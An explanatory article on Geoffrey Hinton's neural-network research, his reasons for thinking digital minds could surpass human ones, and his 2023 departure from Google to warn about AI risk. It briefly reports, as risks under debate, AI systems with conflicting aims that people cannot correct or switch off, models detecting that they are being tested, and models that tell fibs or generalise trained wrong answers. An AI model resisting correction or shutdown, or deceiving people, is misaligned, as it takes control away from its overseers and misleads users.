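# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google and his public warnings about AI risk

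## Hinton's career and the AI risk debate before May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, born in London in 1947. His research helped establish neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). He spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, worked half-time for Google from 2013, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In spring 2023 he left Google and began warning the public that AI could escape human control, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. His earlier career gave his warnings weight, but other people had already been debating the risk for years.

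### How neural networks learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Changing the weights changes what the network computes, as the Association for Computing Machinery explained when it announced the Turing Award (ACM, 2019). A network can learn to recognise a cat without anyone writing rules for it. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the pixels of a cat photograph produce the output "cat". The weights then hold what the network has learned.

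The standard way to work out the adjustments is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out in four pages of the journal *Nature*. First comes a forward pass. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, multiplied by the weights on the way, and sends a result to the layer above. At the top, the program compares the network's output with the desired one:

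E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is what an output unit produced, d is what it should have produced, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the top down, to find ∂E/∂w for every weight w: how much the total error would change if that one weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

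Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small constant, and the whole cycle repeats, often more than a thousand times in the 1986 experiments. The hard part had always been the "hidden" units between input and output. A programmer can specify the right answer for an output unit, but no one knows in advance what a hidden unit ought to represent.

In one of the 1986 demonstrations, Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, and trained a network to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt...". They trained it on 100 of the 104 statements, and it completed the other four correctly. When they inspected the weights, they found that one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of these categories was explicit in the input,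 which represented each person as a separate unit.

A large language model is a very large neural network that learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, had assumed, like most people in AI, that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls discovering decades later that he was wrong. He cites a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that such systems work much better when people put in no linguistic knowledge; the systems acquire it through training. Because the knowledge comes from training, the people who build a language model cannot look up how it works, and they have trouble predicting what it will do.

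### From Edinburgh to Google

Hinton earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and started a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972, choosing to work on neural networks when they were out of favor. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* had described the limits of an early kind of network, and most of the field read it as a refutation of the whole approach. The more respected alternative was symbolic AI, which tried to make machines reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. "People thought I was just completely crazy," Hinton said of that time in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM.

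He gave a fuller account in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had given up on neural networks and kept trying to talk Hinton out of them, often by shouting. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months, then ask for another six. He thinks he survived as a student only because his father belonged to the Royal Society, as Longuet-Higgins did. He also argued that Minsky and Papert had proved less than people believed, because their results covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew of no way to train deeper networks and implied that nobody would find one.

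Backpropagation was an imperfect way to train neural networks, since it is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights. For years sceptics assumed that it would get stuck in poor solutions, but Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this very rarely happened. By then Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1987 he moved to Toronto, according to the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Geoffrey E. Hinton*.

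Neural networks took another two decades to produce results that the rest of the field could not ignore. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network could do one stage of speech recognition slightly better than the existing technology, and by 2012 Google had it running on Android phones. That year Hinton and two more students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs, and almost halved the error rate. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes their network, which had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and which they trained on graphics processors for speed. Researchers now call it AlexNet, after Krizhevsky, and Hinton has described it as his students' work, done "with my help".

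AlexNet learned by backpropagation, as the 1986 networks had. Hinton attributed neural networks' later success largely to bigger datasets and faster processors. Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher of his, stated the practical lesson in the *Neural Net Worth* profile: "You make those networks bigger and bigger and they work better and better."

The three ImageNet winners had formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013. Google did not disclose the price at the time, according to AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013); Fortune (2023) put it at $44 million. Hinton split the next ten years between the university and Google, where he became a vice president and engineering fellow. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT.

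### Who else built it

In March 2019 ACM gave the 2018 Turing Award jointly to Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. By then the press had been calling Hinton a "godfather" for some time, first of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) and then of AI in general. According to the University of Toronto, he told *The Daily Telegraph* that the name left him "slightly embarrassed".

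The nickname is wrong as a claim about invention, and Hinton has said so himself about backpropagation. The 1986 paper acknowledged that David Parker and LeCun had found variants independently. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who runs an AI laboratory in Switzerland, traced the underlying mathematics in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) to work of the early 1960s by Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and others. In 2020 he accused the Honda Foundation of honouring Hinton for other people's inventions. Hinton replied, as reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), that he had never claimed to have invented it, and that David Rumelhart had done so independently, long after people in other fields. Hinton claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. That claim looks sound insofar as the family-tree experiment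 is such a demonstration, and ACM credited him in nearly the same terms.

Other researchers developed or helped develop other parts of the work. Terrence Sejnowski co-invented the Boltzmann machine, an early learning network based on statistical physics that Hinton now calls "a great idea that never worked that well". AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design for images that LeCun developed in the 1980s. Bengio's group did much of the groundwork for language models. It published a landmark paper in 2000 on representing word meanings as patterns of numbers, and later developed a form of "attention", a mechanism that became central to how networks process text.

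The nickname fits Hinton's persistence and teaching. ACM counted Hinton, LeCun and Bengio among a small group who still believed in neural networks in the early 2000s, and Hinton's students produced the results that changed other people's minds. This record doesn't settle who is right about the dangers of AI, since LeCun, whom Wright calls the "anti Hinton", shares the Turing Award and much of the expertise and has become the best-known optimist in the debate.

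### The argument over AI risk in early 2023

People have worried about machines outgrowing their makers for nearly as long as computers have existed. Hinton points to Alan Turing, who in the early 1950s devoted about a sentence to the prospect that smarter machines would end human control. By 2023 there was an established literature on the subject. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, cites in its notes books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with 2022 papers by Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo. These writers differ, but they share a concern with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system had aims that conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. This could pose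 an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Many AI researchers thought AI risk was not worth their time, most often because they believed human-level AI was far off. In the 2019 profile, LeCun said that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Bengio said human-level AI "might take a very long time". Hinton agreed with them then. He later told *The New York Times* that he had expected smarter-than-human AI to be 30 to 50 years away or more, in remarks reprinted in SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023).

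*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, provided a slogan for the view that a language model strings likely words together without understanding any of them. Hinton recalled in the Edinburgh interview that a lot of people called the existential threat science fiction on these grounds. LeCun also argued, according to Wright, that researchers understand the models they build well enough to rule out large, dark surprises. Wright objects that the models' ability to write computer code was itself a surprise, a by-product of training that engineers only refined afterwards.

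The argument that dangerous AI was still far off was the most vulnerable to new developments, because it depended on progress staying slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots. A forecast of several decades was now harder to defend than it had been in 2019. The chatbots provided much less evidence about whether a more capable system would have dangerous aims, or whether people could control it if it did.

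In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The institute said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general, only to the race towards ever-larger and less predictable models.

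Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the institute he founded. Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the language-model critic Gary Marcus also signed. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, refused to sign because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development outright.

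Hinton did not sign either. He said that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies while he was still employed. That cannot fully explain his decision, since The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, Google's sister company, among the signatories. He also disagreed with the central request. In early May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). His absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that he was unworried in March, and his later warnings were not an endorsement of the letter.

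### Technical safety work and public advocacy

People who took AI risk seriously in 2023 could do technical safety work, public advocacy or both. Technical safety work is research that produces methods, experiments or proofs for making AI systems safer or better understood, such as a test that catches a model deceiving its users. Public advocacy uses interviews, speeches, open letters and briefings to try to change what the public or officials believe and do. The pause letter was advocacy, even though one of its requests was public funding for technical safety research. Skill in one kind of work is a poor predictor of skill in the other.

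Research that makes AI more capable belongs under neither heading. Hinton made much the same distinction in an interview for the University of Toronto, where he advised students to compare how many people are making AI systems better with how many are trying to stop them getting out of control, and then to ask where they could make the most difference. By that distinction, backpropagation and AlexNet count as work that makes AI better.

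The 1986 paper contains one borderline case. Rumelhart and colleagues displayed the weights of the family-tree network to see what each hidden unit had learned. This was a tiny example of what safety researchers now call interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, though they did it to show that the learning procedure worked, not for safety reasons. But Hinton took a lesson from such displays that safety researchers would recognise. He told the Edinburgh interviewers that every new way of looking inside a network showed him that his beliefs about what was happening there had been wrong.

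## Why he came to think digital minds could surpass human ones

Before 2023, Hinton expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, but not soon enough for him to worry about it. He was never optimistic about where AI might lead, though, and his older remarks suggest that his views changed less than accounts of a sudden conversion imply.

### What he believed before 2023

When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to repeat an answer from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb, that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Alpañés (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* that Hinton no longer says this and to some extent regrets his life's work.

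Hinton gave a version of the same answer in 2015 to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of superintelligence. Raffi Khatchadourian found the two men talking after a conference at the Royal Society in London and described the exchange that year in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

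Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but less intelligent things in general have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He repeated the example in nearly the same words in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded during Nobel week in Stockholm. So in 2015 he already held a central premise of his later warnings, but he felt no urgency because 2070 was 55 years away.

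That date was late even for the time. Bostrom had polled AI researchers, and their median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, put the chance at 25% by 2030. Hinton told the Nobel interviewer that he had assumed superintelligence was too far off to need attention yet, and that he wished he had worried sooner.

### The new estimate and what moved it

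Hinton had thought AI would take 30 to 50 years, or more, to become more intelligent than people. In the spring of 2023 he cut that estimate to between five and 20 years. He said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether it would happen. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

Hinton's revised estimate has changed little since then. In December 2024 he gave a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI in between five and 20 years, then remembered that he had guessed the same a year earlier and changed it to between four and 19, which kept the range at about 2028 to 2043. In late May 2026 he told an audience in New York that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton also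 expected something comparable to Einstein within about 20 years.

Hinton attributes the change to "a combination of two things" in a June 2026 podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. The first was a chatbot's ability to explain jokes. He had long treated this as a test of real understanding, since explaining why a joke is funny requires understanding quite a lot, and he had expected machines to fail it for years. Then he tried PaLM, Google's large language model. According to Fortune (2024), he gave it a joke he had made up, and it accurately explained why the joke was funny.

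This is thin evidence, since it is one man's recollection of a conversation with a chatbot, with no count of the jokes that PaLM got wrong. But Hinton had chosen the test in advance, and because the joke was his own, PaLM could not have repeated an explanation of it from the web. He could reasonably conclude that his old forecast was too slow, though jokes alone would not have justified concluding that machines would overtake people.

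Hinton came to think digital minds could surpass human ones by comparing two kinds of hardware. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, MIT Sloan reported from a talk he gave in May 2023. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls having always believed that AI would get smarter by becoming more like the brain. Then he realised that digital systems had something "much better than our brains". In an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, published as a transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023.

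### Mortal computation

Hinton reached this view while looking for ways to run neural networks on far less power. Ordinary computers are digital. Their chips are precisely made and use enough power to make every signal clearly a 0 or a 1, so two chips given the same program do exactly the same thing. This exactness makes it possible to separate software from hardware, but it requires a lot of energy.

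An analog chip would let electricity do the arithmetic. Suppose that it represents the activity of each unit as a voltage V and each weight as a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through a connection. The current through one connection is then V × G, and currents that meet on a wire add up by themselves:

I = Σ Vᵢ Gᵢ

This is the weighted sum that a neural network has to compute at every unit, and the chip computes it with very little energy. But no two analog chips behave exactly alike. A network can learn to exploit the quirks of the chip it runs on, but its weights will be of little use on any other chip. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper of December 2022, Hinton called this "mortal computation", because the knowledge dies with the hardware, as it does with a brain.

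A mortal computer also needs a new way to learn. Backpropagation requires an exact mathematical description of what happened on the forward pass, and nobody has one for a chip full of unknown quirks. Hinton's paper replaced the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on "negative" data, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make a quantity called goodness, the sum of its squared activities, high for real data and low for negative data. The layer's estimate that an input is real is

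p = σ(Σ yⱼ² − θ)

where yⱼ is the activity of unit j, θ is a threshold and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. No error signal has to travel backwards. In Hinton's small experiments the method learned somewhat more slowly than backpropagation and on several problems did not generalise quite as well. He did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power was plentiful.

The remaining problem is how to rescue the knowledge before the hardware fails. The usual answer is distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". A teacher sorting photographs into a thousand categories does not only answer "cat". It might give cat a probability of 0.9, dog 0.08 and lorry almost nothing, which tells the student that cats look more like dogs than like lorries. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

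−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for category i and qᵢ is the student's. The student needs no access to the teacher's weights, so the two can run on completely different hardware. Distillation conveys much more than a bare label, which for a thousand categories carries at most about ten bits, but the student still has to work through a great many examples. Hinton regards human teaching as the same sort of process. A listener hears a sentence and adjusts their own brain until they might have said it. He called education "a slow and painful process" in his summary of a Cambridge lecture, printed in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

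### How digital copies share what they learn

Digital networks have a quicker method. Start N copies of a network with identical weights and give each copy a different batch of data of the same size. Copy k works out a change Δwₖ for each weight from its own batch. The copies then exchange these proposals, and all of them make the average change:

Δw = (1/N) Σ Δwₖ

Backpropagation sets each Δwₖ to −ε ∂Eₖ/∂w, where Eₖ is the error on batch k. The average of these changes is therefore −ε times the slope of the average error over all the batches, which is the step one network would have taken after processing all the data alone. Every copy thus learns from data it never processed. This remains true if the copies take many steps before pooling their changes, although the result then only approximates that of a single network.

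The method works only because the copies are identical, so a given weight plays the same part in each. People cannot do this because no connection in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's, and averaging the strengths of their connections would produce nonsense. A digital network can also be restored after the hardware it ran on is gone. Anyone who has saved the weights can run it again years later on new machines, which Hinton likes to describe as having solved the problem of resurrection.

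In Hinton's view, digital computers use far more energy than brains but, unlike brains, can be copied exactly, which lets them pool what they learn. He added in the Cambridge summary that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". He therefore concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

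The step from analog chips to brains is the weakest part of the argument. Engineers have not found a good learning procedure for analog hardware, but one may have evolved in brains. Hinton told Tyson that nobody knows how a brain gets the information it needs to decide which connections to strengthen, so it is hard to be confident that backpropagation works better than whatever the brain does. The claim about copying does not depend on this and is much firmer.

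### The numbers

Hinton usually makes the comparison with round figures. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they pool their changes. That is one bit per weight. Computers often store a weight in 16 bits, which would make the exchange 16 trillion bits. Jason vs the Noise (2026), a personal blog, credits Hinton with the figure for people, about 100 bits per sentence. That figure is plausible in any case, since the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter.

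| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a large language model | about 1 trillion | Hinton, as an order of magnitude |
| Bits in one exchange between copies | about 1 trillion | Hinton, as an order of magnitude |
| The same exchange at 16 bits a weight | 16 trillion | calculated from a common storage format |
| Bits in a sentence | about 100 | attributed to Hinton second-hand |
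| Sentences needed to match one exchange | 10 billion to 160 billion | calculated from the rows above |
| Connections in a human brain | about 100 trillion | Hinton, as an order of magnitude |

Someone who spoke one sentence every three seconds, day and night, would need about 950 years to say 10 billion sentences and about 15,000 years to say 160 billion. But these figures measure only how much information can be sent, and a bit of one kind may not convey as much useful knowledge as a bit of the other. Many of the changes that copies exchange are tiny or redundant. A 100-bit sentence can convey a great deal because the listener already knows so much. Hearing "the bridge is out," for example, may change a driver's plans for the whole afternoon. The advantage in useful knowledge must therefore be much smaller than the ratio of the raw figures, though even a thousandth of that ratio would be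 enormous.

Hinton also compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the roughly one trillion in a large model. A chatbot stores far more facts than any one person knows, with only about 1% as many connections. In 2023 he suggested that backpropagation might therefore be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. The two counts are not directly comparable, since a synapse is a living structure that changes over time, while a weight is one number. Brains also have to run bodies, which takes up connections that a chatbot can use to store facts.

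The ratio is also a poor guide to ability because AI models became much more capable between 2023 and early 2026 without coming close to the brain's total. TIME estimated in 2023 that AI systems might reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years. In February 2026, Hinton still put even big models at around a trillion, with many of them smaller.

### Learning from far less data

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language used to train a chatbot. If intelligence means getting the most out of each experience, people seem to be much better learners.

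Hinton told Tyson that brains and language models are "solving slightly different problems". A person lives for two or three billion seconds and has 100 trillion connections, or about 50,000 for every second of life, so the brain has to learn as much as possible from little experience. A large model has about 1% of the connections and, by his estimate, thousands of times more experience, so it has to pack a huge amount of knowledge into relatively few connections. Backpropagation is very good at that. He sees this difference as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation at all.

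This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim from "a much better learning algorithm" to an algorithm that is better at a different job. When experience is scarce, as in a new war or a patient's rare disease, the brain's way of learning may still be better. The comparison somewhat favors people, since evolution shaped their brains over millions of years and a trained model can also learn some new tasks from a few examples. Still, Hinton himself said in 2026 that the gap in total experience remained very large.

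Data can also run out. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in September 2025 that AI was reaching the limits of what people have written. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports him saying that most machine learning transfers existing human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI" and cannot generate new knowledge. This objection applies to the argument from copying. Copies pool their changes during training, but a chatbot that millions of people use does not ordinarily update its weights as it talks to them. And a thousand copies learning from a thousand sets of human documents will still learn only what the documents contain.

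Hinton compares today's language models to early programs for the board game Go, which learned by predicting experts' moves and could never get much better than the experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo far surpassed the experts by playing against itself, which produced new data to learn from. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning. If a model derives a conclusion from some of its beliefs but already believes the opposite, then a premise, the conclusion or the reasoning is wrong, and the model can learn from the contradiction without any new data. In February 2026, he said he believed Google's Gemini was already starting to work like this.

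Results from 2026 support him in mathematics. On the day of his New York talk in May, an AI proved a result associated with Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. That was not a transfer of existing knowledge in Sutton's sense. It is still unclear how far the method extends beyond mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, but a set of beliefs about history or medicine can be consistent and still false, and a contradiction does not reveal which belief to drop. For those subjects a model needs some contact with the world, which is what Sutton asked for.

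### Whether copying improves judgement

Under the averaging formula, the copies end up where one network would have ended up with all the data. They gain speed and breadth but no independent check on their mistakes, because every copy has the same weights and so the same blind spots. A group of human specialists also learns imperfectly, but its members have learned different things and can catch one another's mistakes.

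Hinton gave Tyson an example of the danger, in which researchers take a model that is good at mathematics and train it to give wrong answers. The model seems to learn that wrong answers are acceptable, rather than getting worse at mathematics as the researchers might expect. It starts giving wrong answers on other subjects too, although it still has the knowledge to answer correctly. Copies of a model would share this lesson as efficiently as any other.

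He also mentioned a Microsoft system for diagnosing illness, in which several copies of an AI play different roles and discuss a case. He said it does better than most doctors. The copies exchange words, as people do, and the benefit seems to come from their different roles, so the system is evidence more for the value of discussion among copies than for averaging weights. It also shows that many easily made copies can be useful in ways his original argument left out.

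In the same interview Hinton described current models as answering any question like "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs". After the Erdős proof three months later, that description was too modest for mathematics, where choosing a promising approach is a kind of judgement. Hinton does not infer good intentions or good judgement about people from a proof, and it would be a mistake to do so. "There's a lot more to a being than intelligence," he said in New York, and he complained that companies were putting little effort into the rest.

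### Whether language models understand

Many critics would reject the comparison between digital and human minds because they deny that language models understand anything. Hinton calls the "stochastic parrot" description "complete nonsense". His short reply is that nobody can answer a question without understanding it. That reply is inadequate, because a pocket calculator answers arithmetic questions without understanding them.

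His longer reply starts with a network that he and his colleagues trained on two family trees in the 1980s, which he now calls a tiny language model. He said in Bristol in June 2025 that it unified two theories of meaning, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. One is that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and the other is that it lies in a set of features. The features of "cat" include being animate, furry, whiskered and perhaps a pet, and "dog" shares many of them. The network learned features for each word and how the features of earlier words predict those of the next, so the relations between words come from how their features interact. Hinton thinks that large language models do this on a vast scale, that people do it too, and that this is what understanding is.

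Hinton also sees the models' mistakes as evidence that they resemble human minds. Chatbots invent details, which the industry calls hallucination. Hinton prefers "confabulation", the psychologists' word for false memories that a person sincerely believes. His example is John Dean, who testified under oath about meetings in Richard Nixon's White House without knowing that tapes existed. Dean placed people in meetings they had not attended and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers, but he conveyed the truth about the cover-up. Hinton argues that brains and chatbots both rebuild memories from connection strengths rather than retrieving them from a file. The parallel is a fair answer to the claim that such errors prove chatbots don't understand, though it doesn't prove that they do.

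Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, answered Hinton within days of the New York talk. He wrote that language models are "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings" and that their human-sounding words are no evidence of inner states. He quoted Pope Leo XIV in support: "True comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation." Hinton had addressed the role of experience in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He said that a machine could in principle think without senses, but that in practice it is much easier to build an intelligent system that has them.

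This debate combines two questions: what a system can do with language, and whether it experiences anything. Evidence can settle much of the first. A program that explains a new joke or finds an unexpected route to a proof has whatever kind of understanding those tasks require, and the results of 2026 have made it very hard to maintain that such programs only rearrange familiar phrases. Test scores cannot settle whether the system experiences anything.

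Hinton's public claims about whether AI has experiences have grown bolder over time. In October 2024, Fortune described him as careful to say that AI is not self-aware in the way humans are. By June 2025, he was arguing that language models have subjective experiences, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. A year later, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said, "I believe they're already conscious." He may have changed his mind less than this suggests, because he has said he rarely stresses the view for fear of putting people off his safety warnings.

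Hinton maintains that most people misunderstand what "subjective experience" means. In his lectures he imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, which makes the chatbot point to one side of an object. When told about the prism, the chatbot replies that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. Hinton says the chatbot is using the words as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its perception to be right. He also notes that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" that they are being tested, and that in everyday speech awareness means consciousness.

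The point about "aware" is weak, because people use such words loosely about all sorts of machines, and critics reply that a model can detect a test without feeling anything. The prism example is better, but it assumes that an experience is nothing more than what a system could report about it, which his opponents deny. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares believing that a chatbot is conscious to believing a convincing deepfake. In both cases, the evidence should be judged by where it came from, however lifelike its details. A model trained on human writing would talk about experiences whether or not it had any.

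Hinton's argument from copying concerns how fast a system can acquire knowledge, so it applies equally to a system that feels nothing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, does not need to enjoy chess to win. It therefore does not follow that "much of the urgency deflates", as Lichtenberg writes, if AI systems are not really beings.

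## Leaving Google and the reasons he gave

Hinton was still working part-time for Google when he became alarmed about AI, and he discussed the danger on American television before he resigned. He left in late April 2023, aged 75. Many news reports said he had quit to warn the world, and some implied he was protesting against Google. He denied the protest claim the day it appeared, and in 2025 he said he had mainly wanted to retire.

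### From the CBS interview to the conference talk

Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). The written version, CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023), came out on 25 March, about a month before Hinton left Google. When Silva-Braga asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton, then a Google vice president, answered that it was "not inconceivable". Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quoted the remark after he left.

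Reports differ on when Hinton told Google he was leaving. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives March. Thomas Ricker, writing for The Verge on 1 May, gives "last month", meaning April. Both articles summarise a New York Times article published that day, and Ricker's phrase seems to come from it. April is therefore the better date, and Popular Science probably miscounted.

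On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) places the call before his official departure but does not report what they discussed. On Monday 1 May CNN reported that he had left "last week", so his last day was probably between 27 and 30 April. Fortune says he left in May, which is when his departure became public.

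The Times published its article, by Cade Metz, on Monday 1 May. Ten minutes later Lazarus met Hinton at his home in north London to interview him for The Spectator. Hinton also spoke to the BBC that day and posted a correction on Twitter. He wrote that Metz had made it sound as if he had resigned in order to criticise Google. His real reason, he said, was to be able to discuss AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

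Google confirmed that Hinton had retired after 10 years overseeing its research team in Toronto, the Associated Press reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked Hinton, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Dean also said that Google was "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly", in a statement quoted in BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He did not dispute Hinton's warnings or promise any changes in response.

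MIT Technology Review published an interview with him on Tuesday 2 May, according to Fortune (2023), and the next day he spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference the magazine runs. The magazine had billed this appearance as his "first post-resignation interview" in *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quits Google* (2023), but he had already given several interviews by the time he spoke.

### Protest, free speech or retirement

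Hinton has consistently denied that he left Google in protest. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview broadcast on 9 May, he complained that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things, and called this "more or less the opposite of the truth." Two years later he said he hadn't been cross with anything Google was doing. Lazarus reports that he had once left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, but he has never described leaving Google as a resignation on principle.

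Hinton probably helped keep the story going by telling CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" about AI systems getting control over people. WNYC Studios later introduced the remark as the specific reason he had left. A whistleblower usually exposes an employer's misconduct, but Hinton was warning about a technology that several companies were building. Mohammad Hosseini, an associate editor of the journal *Accountability in Research*, objected to the phrase in West Hawaii Today (2023), writing that if Hinton really wanted to blow the whistle, he should reveal what was happening inside Google. Hosseini was right to object to the phrase, though Hinton may have had no misconduct to reveal.

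The other two motives both date from the first day. Sara Brown also mentions his age in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, her article for MIT's business school about the EmTech talk. Hinton gave his fullest later account in a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, which The Singju Post transcribed.

| Date | Occasion | Reasons he gave | Source |
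|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Tweet | To discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google | Neowin |
| 1 May 2023 | BBC interview | "I'm 75, so it's time to retire" | BBC |
| 1 May 2023 | Spectator interview | Age and difficulty with technical work; more credible praise of Google; self-censorship | Lazarus |
| 2 May 2023 | MIT Technology Review interview | To discuss safety without worrying about Google's business | Associated Press |
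| 3 May 2023 | EmTech Digital talk | Partly age, partly his new view of digital intelligence | Brown |
| 9 May 2023 | PBS interview | To speak without having to consider Google's interests | PBS |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | Mainly to retire; a conference talk set the timing | The Singju Post |

Hinton told Bartlett that his "main reason" for leaving was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, and joked that he had "done a very bad job of that". He was finding programming harder and making many more mistakes, which annoyed him. He chose the exact timing so that he could talk freely at the MIT Technology Review conference.

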